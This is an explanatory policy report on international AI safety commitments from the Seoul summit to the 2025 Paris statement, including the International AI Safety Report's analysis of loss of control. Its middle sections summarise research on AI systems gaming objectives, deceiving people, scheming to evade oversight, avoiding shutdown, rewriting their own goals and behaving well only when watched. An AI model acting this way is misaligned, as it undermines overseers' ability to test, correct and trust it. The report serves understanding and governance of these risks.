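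That last promise is firmer than anything governments committed to at Seoul, but it is voluntary, and each company sets the threshold that triggers it, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". In a comment published by the British government, Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said regulation would have to accompany it.

Many companies missed the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites a civil society tracker published afterwards, which found that six of the 16 companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

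More companies published frameworks later. Four companies signed after the summit, and the December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted 12 published frameworks, ten of them from original signatories. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its index of frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI among the signatories without one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

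The frameworks show how companies interpreted "severe risks", which they were free to define. All 12 in METR's comparison cover some form of misuse, most often biological weapons or cyberattacks. Only four, those of Naver, xAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic, list loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication as a distinct threat. Meta's and G42's list only weapons and cyberattacks. Several others, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, cover systems that automate AI research or improve themselves. Such systems could make control harder, but METR treats them as a separate threat. A company could therefore keep its Seoul promise in full without addressing loss of control, the subject of paragraph 1.4.

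### The promise to identify thresholds

Governments made a parallel promise about their own thresholds, which are points fixed in advance beyond which developers must take extra precautions. In aviation, for example, the US regulator limits the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

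For AI, there are several possible kinds of threshold:

- A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, as in aviation.
- A capability threshold depends on what a model can do and on the safeguards around it, for example whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen.
- A training compute threshold depends on how much computing power the developer used to train the model.
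- A red line marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

In the Ministerial Statement, governments said they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without proper safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The plan covered weapons assistance and evasion of oversight, because governments had just described both as severe risks.

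This was only a promise to work on proposals for thresholds, but officials and journalists made it sound firmer. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe", and Computer Weekly ran a headline about 27 nations and the EU setting "red lines".

The most substantial work in the following months came from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) reported the results of a survey and a public consultation held between August and October 2024. Of the 379 experts invited to respond to 98 statements, 166 took part. Most respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that different thresholds should serve different purposes, and that companies should disclose when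 a model crosses one. They were divided over how to set specific thresholds and what role computing power should play, since it is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is.

Some respondents doubted that thresholds were the right tool at all. The survey probably understates such doubts, because Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were.

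The same doubt came up when the organisers presented early results to an expert group in November 2024. An OECD summary (2025) records the argument that a threshold makes most sense where risk rises sharply beyond some point, as with a speed limit, and may not suit other cases. Participants also separated two questions involved in setting a threshold: how large the risk is, which researchers can measure at least in principle, and how much risk to accept, which is a value judgement.

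A few days later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies, met in San Francisco. Its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) mentioned thresholds as one possible standard for judging risks but proposed none. By January 2025, the government promise on thresholds was already getting less attention. Dennis and colleagues listed three initiatives on which the Paris summit should report progress (the companies' frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes), but did not include government thresholds.

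On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session on frontier AI thresholds at a side event. The programme, in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), referred to the Seoul "ambition" and listed the OECD survey as a separate initiative, so the survey was not itself the governments' proposal. The panel included specialists from the nuclear and aviation industries and people from Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office.

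According to the OECD's account, participants thought aviation's approach would be hard to copy because frontier systems change constantly, have little record of past incidents, and have so many uses that their risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that the nuclear industry had also been new when discussion of its thresholds began. Participants warned against applying one standard to every danger, since cybercrime is well established while the risks of autonomous systems are newer. This is a particular difficulty for paragraph 1.4, where ministers had asked for more data. The session ended with open questions about how to measure risks, how to build agreement and what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

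The governments do not appear to have published a joint proposal before the Paris summit or agreed any thresholds there. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a commentary in an AI policy newsletter, argued that Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises and instead "ignored them entirely". That is too strong if the side event counts as part of the summit, but the event was only a panel discussion, not a proposal by 27 governments. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues still found it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

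Weak wording does not fully explain why governments did not set thresholds. In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, leaders used the equally soft phrase "shared ambition" for an international network of safety institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work that November with ten founding members. Governments could build the network largely from existing institutes, but to set thresholds they would have had to agree on how to measure each risk and how much of it to tolerate, and the experts they consulted had settled neither question.

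Lawmakers have since required thresholds but let developers choose them. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, signatories define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

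## The first two editions of the Report, May 2024 and January 2025

The interim edition of the Report came out as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The full edition of January 2025 has about ten pages on loss of control and about nine on biological and chemical attacks, although there was much more test evidence for one danger than for the other.

### How the experts work

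Besides the Expert Advisory Panel, three groups work under Bengio. The writing group drafts the chapters, senior advisers guide and support the writers, and a secretariat collects the Panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The secretariat, hosted by Britain's AI Safety Institute, also advises Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers, which gives British officials some influence over presentation. UK government rules require the Panel to meet at least twice during work on each edition.

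Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim edition and 96 to the next. Most of the increase was in the writing group, which grew from 16 people to 29. The contributors had quite different outlooks. Stuart Russell, who gave the example of the coffee-fetching machine, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University were both senior advisers to the two editions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a critique of demands for firm evidence before governments act, lists a text by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among the prominent calls for evidence-based policy. Kapoor joined the writing group for the 2025 edition.

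The organisers took no input from companies for the interim edition, to avoid conflicts of interest. For the 2025 edition, they invited industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Zhipu AI. OpenAI is not among the reviewers, although its tests of its own o1 model supplied much of the new evidence on biological weapons and loss of control.

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues credit the British-led process with accomplishing a great deal in a short time, but note its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. Their assessment may not be fully independent, since the name of Claire Dennis, one of the two lead authors, also appears in the 2025 edition's list of secretariat staff.

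Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government. When the Report describes loss of control as hypothetical, it summarises the writers' reading of the research, and Bengio may personally be more or less worried.

### The one recorded dissent

The interim edition records differing views from only one Panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. They appear as two entries on a page near the end, headed "Differing views".

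The first entry concerns tone, which Seoighe found "excessively negative". Seoighe accepted that the Report described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest a bleak outlook whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might therefore take it less seriously. In the second entry, Seoighe asked future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information. Seoighe also asked them to cover human rights assessments made before a system is built or released, and called the lack of these a significant omission.

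Neither entry disputes a particular claim about loss of control. The nominees of China and the United States, among others, could have asked for a note on that chapter but did not. This is weak evidence that they agreed with it, because a member might have had the draft changed beforehand or might not have thought a note worth requesting.

The 2025 edition's table of contents lists no page of differing views, although the UK government states that the experts followed the same principles and procedures. Seoighe was still on the Panel. One of that edition's key findings is that "AI does not happen to us", and it warns that uncertainty about the future can evoke fatalism. This may have been meant to answer Seoighe's first objection, though the writers do not say so. The contributors do write that they disagree on several questions, "minor and major", so the lack of such a page does not mean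 that they had reached consensus.

### Loss of control in the interim edition

The interim edition's chapter on loss of control covers scenarios in which society can "no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even once it is clear that they are causing harm. AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human involvement. The 2025 definition covers any general-purpose system and depends on whether people have a clear path to regaining control, regardless of what harm the system is doing.

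The Report adds that a lack of control is not harmful in itself, though it makes various harms more likely. It judged the risk from the systems of early 2024 to be negligible, because agents were still unreliable at tasks with many steps. But agents were improving fast from a low base. On two difficult benchmarks, their accuracy had risen by factors of 2.2 and 7.1 within a few months.

The Report's argument for concern begins with a familiar fault in AI systems, which can "game" an objective by achieving it in a way nobody wanted. Chatbots trained to win users' approval, for example, learn to agree with users' opinions, whether or not these are true. Some research suggested that more capable systems game objectives more, because they can find more ways to meet them. But some recent, more capable systems had been easier to control than their predecessors, thanks to better training and oversight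 methods. The Report concluded that nobody knew whether control would become easier or harder.

The Report then discusses mathematical models of idealised agents that pursue a goal and plan well. In these models, many agents would resist interference, gather resources and avoid being switched off, because this helps them reach their goals. Researchers call such behaviour power-seeking. The Report applies these results to real systems only with caution, because most of the models assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have substantial influence over the goals a system acquires. It also cites philosophical work arguing that a random goal does not imply all of these behaviours. One mathematical result and some early experiments weakly supported the concern under more realistic conditions. In a few case studies, AI systems had learned to create false beliefs in others without being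 told to, because doing so helped them reach a goal.

The interim edition already contains the argument that commercial pressure and overreliance on AI could weaken supervision. It also raises a concern about automated decisions in government, the military and the courts.

An irreversible loss of control need not be a catastrophe, however. The May 2024 edition notes that computer viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without causing the internet to collapse. The January 2025 edition repeats the comparison, citing a 1989 article on an early internet worm. The comparison applies better to weak systems that copy themselves than to very capable ones, because the agents in these scenarios would make new plans when someone tried to remove them, which an ordinary virus does not do.

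### Capability and use in the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition organises the chapter around the two conditions for active loss of control, which are that a system can undermine control and that it does so.

For the first condition, the writers list ten capabilities that researchers, many of them at AI companies, have proposed as relevant:

| Capability | What the system could do |
|---|---|
| Agent capabilities | Make and carry out plans, use tools and delegate tasks across several fields |
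| Deception | Systematically produce false beliefs in others |
| Scheming | Find ways to reach goals that involve evading oversight |
| Theory of mind | Infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Use information about itself, where it is running and how people can modify it |
| Persuasion | Convince people to act or to believe something |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Create or maintain copies or variants of itself, and adjust how it does so |
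| AI development | Modify itself or build more capable AI systems |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Develop and use cyberweapons |
| General research and development | Do research and develop technology in many fields |

The Report defines every capability on the list by what a system does or produces, including those whose names suggest a human mind, such as "scheming". According to the Report, experts do not know which combination of these capabilities, if any, would be enough for a loss of control. The answer depends partly on a system's surroundings. A system with access to a power grid could do more with modest abilities than one in a closed test environment. Better safeguards would also raise the level of ability a system needs, and some AI progress could improve those safeguards.

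The newest evidence in the 2025 edition came from o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI tested o1 for all ten capabilities, or paid others to do so, and found rudimentary versions of several. One outside organisation reported that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming and had improved strongly on theory-of-mind tasks. The 2025 edition called the overall advance since the interim edition "modest" and reported that experts agreed existing systems could not create any meaningful risk of active loss of control. It also warned that many of the capabilities had no widely accepted benchmark and that researchers disagreed about how to interpret some results.

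The Report said that how soon AI might develop capabilities sufficient for loss of control depended on the pace of progress, which could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. It said such capabilities could not be ruled out within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but were otherwise unlikely in that time.

The evidence in the January 2025 edition was already becoming dated when it was published. In a note added after the text was finished, Bengio reported that OpenAI had announced early results for a newer model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had thought out of reach until recently. He described the results as relevant to loss of control, among other risks, but added that nobody outside OpenAI yet had information about how o3 performed in practice.

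### Why a system might undermine control

A system with these capabilities might never use them against its overseers. It could use them that way because a person told it to, but most discussions of loss of control are about misalignment. The Report discusses two main ways training can produce a misaligned system.

Goal misspecification occurs when the feedback or other inputs used in training do not match what the developer wants. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), which Bengio describes, people with little time rated an AI system's text summaries. The summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and often included invented quotations that the raters took for real. The raters had rewarded the system for convincing them, although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone.

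Such problems could get worse as systems take on work that people find hard to check. A manager can judge a one-page summary fairly easily, but not a plan with thousands of steps. There was also evidence for optimism. Human feedback had already made chatbots much less likely to produce offensive text, and in some experiments AI systems had helped people give faster or more accurate feedback.

The other cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place, and the system learned to go to that place. When the researchers moved the coin, the system went to the old location instead of the coin. The researchers could not have told during training which of the two goals the system had learned,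 the coin or the place, because both led to the same behaviour.

The example involved a simple system built for one purpose. The Report found little evidence that misgeneralisation was then a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI, and a wider range of training examples usually reduces it. It raised concern about a form of misgeneralisation that only more capable systems could show. A system able to work out whether anyone is watching could learn to behave well only under observation, much as a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off it only while its owner is at home.

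Researchers call this deceptive alignment, meaning misalignment hidden behind behaviour that at first looks good. It matters for control because people usually judge a system by how it behaves in tests. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to be deceptive and found that the deception persisted through safety training, which suggests that standard methods may fail to remove it. But they had trained the deception in deliberately, so the experiment does not show how likely it is to arise by accident. According to the 2025 edition, researchers had studied deceptive alignment mainly in artificial settings like this one, and there was little evidence about how often it would occur in practice.

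Denison and colleagues (2024) found behaviour that was closer to unplanned. The edition cites their work elsewhere as an example of general-purpose systems trying to rewrite their own goals. This was also a laboratory result, and it showed an attempt rather than a successful escape from control.

### What the mathematical models leave out

By January 2025, the mathematical argument was stronger than the interim edition's account of random goals, but it was still far from a forecast. In a 2023 paper, Krakovna and Kramar found that most of the ways a capable, goal-directed system could generalise from its training would lead to power-seeking.

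As a toy example of the counting involved, suppose a system can bring about ten outcomes, only one of which is still possible after its operator switches it off. If the system is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, it does better by staying on in nine cases out of ten. Avoiding shutdown helps with most possible goals because the system has more options while it is running.

The weak point is the assumption that all ten preferences are equally likely. If training makes the system very likely to prefer the one outcome compatible with being switched off, the chance that it resists could be close to zero. Bengio calls this an important limitation of some key models, which assume for simplicity that every way of generalising is equally likely. Real training favours some ways over others, and researchers did not understand the process well enough to say which.

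It is also unclear whether the concept of a "goal" fits language models well. In a mathematical model, the researcher writes the goal down, but nobody can read a language model's goal in the same way. The Report concluded that the mathematical models do not directly show that undermining control is likely in practice. They do show that if training gives a sufficiently capable system the wrong goal, that goal is disproportionately likely to be one that resisting control would serve.

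The chapter ends by calling for more studies of current capabilities and trends, a clearer account of which capabilities a loss of control would require, and closer observation of misalignment in existing systems. It also calls for research on when alignment becomes easier or harder as systems improve, and for more realistic mathematical models. Passive loss of control had received particularly little study. According to the chapter, evidence from independent evaluators would be especially valuable because companies have a financial interest in the results of tests on their own products.

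The Report also says little about how loss of control would lead to catastrophe, noting that researchers had described the paths only "in broad strokes". Some researchers compare the possible fate of humanity with that of species threatened by human control of the environment. This comparison conveys the scale of the concern but does not explain how such an outcome would happen.

### The comparison with biological and chemical attacks

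The chapter on biological and chemical attacks also describes a catastrophe that had not happened, but it draws on many more measurements. That was a change from the interim edition, which had found only a few studies of whether AI helps a malicious person more than the internet does, with mixed results. The interim edition had found no clear evidence of a current threat from biological misuse, and had not assessed chemical, radiological and nuclear risks because too little scientific work existed.

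By the 2025 edition, tests of o1 had shown greater capability in tasks related to biological weapons. Bengio reports that evaluators rated o1's plans for producing such weapons above those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to the experts' 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. Accuracy in finding errors in laboratory plans rose from 57% to 73%. On questions about the release of biological weapons, accuracy rose from 15% for GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, to 80% for o1 four months later. OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its assessment of the risk from "low" to "medium".

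The chapter on loss of control gives no test scores. It reports that o1 had rudimentary versions of some capabilities, but not how far these were from the level a system would need to escape control. Nobody could have measured that distance, because experts had not agreed on what level was necessary.

| | Biological and chemical attacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| What testers had measured | Answers, written plans and the ability to find errors | Rudimentary versions of several proposed capabilities |
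| Comparison with people | Experts with a PhD | None reported |
| Account of how the harm would happen | Known stages, from planning to release | No agreement on which capabilities would be enough |
| What stands in the way of better evidence | Secrecy, and bans on some tests | Few accepted benchmarks, and disputes over what results mean |
| What remained untested or hypothetical | Whether a novice could carry out a plan | Whether a capable system would undermine control on its own |

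Even so, the percentages on biological weapons are limited evidence about real attacks, because a good plan does not give anyone the materials, skill or equipment to carry it out. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, and nobody had published a test of how well novices did laboratory work when following a chatbot's instructions. o1 also often omitted important safety information, such as when an experiment could produce an explosive substance. In one set of tests, a model scored 100% on simulated mass production and 80% on simulated delivery. The details were not public, so it was unclear how well these simulations reflected the practical difficulties, which had defeated some state weapons programmes.

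Some of the most useful evidence was secret. Governments and companies withhold information about malicious actors, the technical obstacles those actors face and some safety assessments, because publishing it could help an attacker. International treaties also limit research that involves making more dangerous pathogens or toxins. A government with access to classified research might therefore know considerably more about this risk than the Report's writers did, and might find it larger or smaller than the public evidence suggests. The chapter on loss of control does not mention classified evidence. The main obstacle to assessing that risk was that researchers had not yet agreed on what to measure.

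Researchers could also test some defences against biological misuse. One study in the chapter found that certain software for screening DNA orders missed many dangerous sequences redesigned by AI tools, but that an update would let current systems detect about 97% of them. The chapter on loss of control has no comparable figure for any safeguard.

The evidence on weapons was therefore better, but it concerned a narrower question. Testers only had to measure how much a system helps someone who already intends harm. Unintended loss of control also depends on the system's own propensities, which a test of ability does not measure. There were more results on weapons partly because that question was easier to test, so the difference does not show that loss of control was less likely.

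Many of the new results for both risks also came from one company's evaluations of a single model. Independent tests could have changed the assessment of either risk, and newer tests were available for the 2026 edition.

### The evidence dilemma

The interim edition invoked the precautionary principle in its conclusion, the idea that serious possible harm can justify action before proof. It argued that this principle implied an urgent need for consensus and for resources to understand and address the risks. The corresponding passage in the 2025 edition still stresses urgency but no longer mentions the principle. Bengio instead presents the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early and waiting for proof, as a key finding.

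The dilemma arises because AI can improve suddenly, while good evidence about its effects takes time to gather. The Report gives the example of students cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school could not have known in advance whether to wait for solid statistics and risk responding after cheating had spread, or to redesign all its exams at the first rumour and risk wasting the effort.

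The Report describes two kinds of arrangement that may ease the dilemma. In one, a company or government agrees beforehand on measures to take effect if new evidence of a risk appears, which is close to what governments at Seoul had hoped to do with thresholds. In the other, a developer must provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. Both depend on tests that can distinguish a dangerous system from a safe one.

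Such tests may not work for loss of control, because a system might behave well only while people are watching. A good result could then mean either that the system is safe or that it has recognised the test. Mild failures do occur in public, such as when a chatbot threatened a philosophy professor, but they do not show how likely a serious one is. The most convincing evidence would be an actual loss of control, but by definition people would then have no clear way to regain control, so it might be too late to improve the tests.

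Preparation also takes time. If the risk is substantial, reducing it will require advances in technical safety research and new capacity to evaluate and govern AI. The Report warns that waiting until the danger is clear might not leave enough time for this work, but it limits the warning to scenarios with extremely rapid progress and widespread deceptive alignment. Waiting looks more reasonable if progress is slow and misalignment is easy to see. The Report also reminds governments that preparation has costs and that the risk may never materialise.

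Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) addresses the dilemma from a developer's perspective. It acknowledges that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. Under this approach, the company itself decides which risks to address now and which to defer until it knows more about the capabilities behind them. It expects to foresee the deferred risks in time, but this depends on safety research speeding up along with AI, which is a substantial condition.

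Others disagree about how much evidence governments should demand. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* accepts that evidence is indispensable but warns against setting too high a standard of evidence for action. On the other side, it quotes an article by seventeen authors who want risks to "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The two positions conflict over measures such as a ban or a long pause, which would be costly if the danger turned out to be small. They conflict much less over independent testing and research into misalignment, which are fairly cheap and would produce some of the evidence whose absence causes the dilemma.

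Governments soon began to use the term "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) quotes the Report's account of the dilemma and builds directly on the Report in assessing the state of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* made helping policymakers deal with the dilemma its stated overall aim.

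## The Paris statement, February 2025

The UK government released the 2025 edition of the Report to inform the third summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Governments there adopted the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", which does not mention the Report, misuse or loss of control.

The organisers had widened the agenda well before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper for EU ambassadors, lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

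### Priorities and initiatives

The signatories set out six priorities. They want to widen access to AI, to make it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and to encourage innovation without letting a few firms dominate the market. They also want AI to have good effects on work, to be environmentally sustainable, and to be governed with better international coordination.

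Nine countries (Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia) founded a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared data, models, auditing and computing power. Signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. None of these initiatives involves testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, which governments and companies had planned at Bletchley.

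The signatories recommitted to two United Nations projects: a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This panel is separate from the one that advises on the Report.

### The passages on safety

The fifth of the statement's six paragraphs is devoted to safety and has three sentences. In the first, the signatories write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". Technology companies commonly use "trust and safety" to mean keeping abuse and harmful content off their platforms, so the phrase leaves unclear which dangers the signatories had in mind. In the second, they "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. In the third, they promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

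A search of the final text for the main terms of the earlier declarations finds very few of them:

| Term | In the Paris statement |
|---|---|
| Misuse, malicious use | Absent |
| Control | Absent |
| Alignment | Absent; "align" and "aligned" occur once each, about coordinating governance work and about follow-up that fits the summit's aims |
| Oversight | Absent |
| Catastrophic, severe | Absent |
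| Frontier AI | Absent |
| Risk | Once, in the promise on information integrity |
| Safety | Four times: in a list of governance questions, in "Trust and Safety", in the name of the Bletchley summit, and in praise of past cooperation |
| Safe, secure | Twice each, in lists of qualities that AI should have |

The Paris statement omits misuse almost as completely as it omits loss of control. It does not mention cybersecurity or biotechnology, which governments had named as particular concerns at Bletchley, or chemical and biological weapons, to which ministers had devoted a paragraph at Seoul.

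The promise on information integrity is a partial exception. It covers some misuse of AI, such as spreading a faked video of a politician, but also unintended harm, such as a chatbot inventing a quotation. The signatories treat risks to information integrity as existing, whereas the Bletchley governments said only that frontier AI may amplify disinformation. The statement contains nothing comparable on loss of control. It omits even "human oversight", which governments endorsed at both earlier summits and which could cover passive loss of control. The closest term is "human-centric", which is too vague to rule anything in or out.

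The signatories also said little about earlier commitments. Dennis and colleagues had wanted Paris to report progress on three initiatives. The signatories mention only one of these, the companies' safety frameworks, as part of the "voluntary commitments", and do not ask whether companies had kept them. They also omit the Seoul ministers' promise to work on risk thresholds. However, nobody withdrew any earlier commitment. The Paris statement praises the Bletchley summit, and governments that signed both texts remained signatories to both.

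### How the text changed

The safety paragraph did not change in the twelve days before governments adopted the statement on 11 February. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces in full a draft dated 30 January. The draft's three sentences on safety are identical to those in the version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February and to those in the adopted statement.

The versions differ mainly in one sentence on governance. In the Council's version, the signatories "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the leaked draft and the final text, they only take note of discussions in other forums. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, co-chairs of the working group responsible for the mapping, describes seven months of meetings between 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies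 and ten civil society groups, with safety frameworks among the subjects covered. It is unclear why the mapping sentence was added and later dropped. Because of this change, EU governments, which had finished voting on 6 February, seem to have approved a slightly different text from the one the summit adopted.

The other changes in the final version add missing details. It gives the number of countries taking part in the summit as "over 100", names the platform's nine founders, and adds a footnote linking its call for dialogue to an older UN process, the World Summit on the Information Society.

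Larger changes came earlier. The European Commission showed drafts to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January, according to the Council paper. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported that the drafters had scaled back their ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. The Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), a separate commitment by companies, quotes a preamble to the declaration that promises to protect "human rights, fundamental freedoms and the environment" and to promote social justice. The preamble that governments adopted contains no such promise, so the quotation probably comes from a discarded draft.

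Hersey's examples of what the drafters cut do not include safety. The drafters may have dropped a stronger passage on safety before 30 January, or never written one.

### Who signed

The list of signatories grew after the summit. The French presidency's list of 11 February has 58 numbered country entries, the figure The Brussels Times reported that day, but Estonia appears twice, so it names 57 countries. The presidency said more might join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). By 13 February the list had 61 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025).

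The first list also includes 15 organisations. Some are intergovernmental, such as the OECD and UNESCO, but the company Hugging Face and the non-profit Partnership on AI signed too, which is unusual for a declaration that heads of government adopt.

India signed the Paris statement, as did China, Brazil and Ireland, the three Bletchley signatories missing from the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of 11 February, but their absence attracted much less attention.

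### Why the United Kingdom refused

Downing Street told reporters on the day that Britain had not signed because the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with "harder questions" about national security. The government repeated these two reasons for months. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) also reported Downing Street's view that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, and the prime minister's spokesperson was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

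PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that a British government source said there was specific language the UK had been unable to amend. Lord Vallance, a science minister, was asked in writing whether the government would suggest amendments. His answer of 26 February, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the same two reasons and proposes no amendments. In a House of Lords debate on 29 April, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025), Baroness Kramer asked directly which words the government had wanted removed. Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details".

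In a letter to another peer on 24 July, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the UK "agreed with much" of the declaration and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Vallance had used almost the same sentence in February.

The explanations for Britain's refusal do not support reading it as a protest at the missing references to loss of control, even though Britain had pressed that subject at Bletchley. "National security and the challenge AI poses to it" most naturally suggests misuse by hostile states, terrorists and hackers. It might also include systems that nobody can control, but neither minister said so.

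### Why the United States refused

The Law Gazette noted that the American government declined to give its reasons for not signing, so what is known comes from journalists' sources and Vice-President JD Vance's speech to the summit. Vance warned against "excessive regulation" and ideological bias. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) presented these concerns as the main American reservations.

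The unofficial accounts mostly concern language unrelated to safety. An official present at the talks told the Financial Times that wording on multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to the copy of the article in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The Times reported, in an article reposted by Storyfa, that the Americans had pushed to remove phrases such as "inclusive", "sustainable for people and the planet" and "international frameworks". The final statement kept all three.

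A report in The Times bears on loss of control. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, it said the United States had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If so, the United States failed on two of the three, because the final text discusses AI's effect on the environment and refers to the UN several times. The final text does not discuss existential risk, but neither did the draft of 30 January, which also had the passages on the UN and the environment. American pressure may have kept the subject out, but it is at least as likely that the hosts had never planned to include it.

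### What the hosts intended

The French organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* has a section on trusted AI, which promises work on cybersecurity, information manipulation and "the serious risks that could result from malicious use". The section also promises to review companies' voluntary safety commitments, but it does not mention loss of control. In the section on public interest AI, the envoy Martin Tisné writes that "society must remain in control", but he is discussing collective choices about matters such as jobs and medical treatment. The organisers also warn of inequality between those who control AI and those who use it. They are concerned with who holds power over the technology and do not discuss systems that escape supervision.

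Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". In her opening remarks to a French parliamentary committee on 5 February, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), she named two concrete initiatives, a foundation for AI in the public interest and a coalition for sustainable AI, neither of which was about safety. By contrast, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust and fostering adoption" in the UK government's press release on the Report, and wanted the work of Bengio's team to continue in the long term.

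### Safety elsewhere at the summit

Participants discussed safety, including loss of control, mainly at the around 100 side events. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that some of these focused on loss of human control. Bengio was "omnipresent" at the side events, discussing the risks of the most powerful models. Companies that had published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul did not present them at the summit, and used the stage to show new products.

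The OECD's calendar included a range of events. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters on 6 and 7 February, where the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton spoke. On 7 February the OECD launched a framework for companies to report how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. On 9 February a meeting called AI Safety Connect presented a catalogue of safety tools and discussed cooperation between safety institutes. These events presented the subject to many specialists, but several were by invitation only, and none committed the governments meeting at the Grand Palais to anything.

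Misuse featured more clearly in the programme. The Paris Peace Forum's *Forging global cooperation on AI risks* (2025), a contribution to the summit, is about people who use AI for attacks, mainly cyberattacks. According to the press kit, 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts would spend half a day practising their response to cyber crises involving AI systems.

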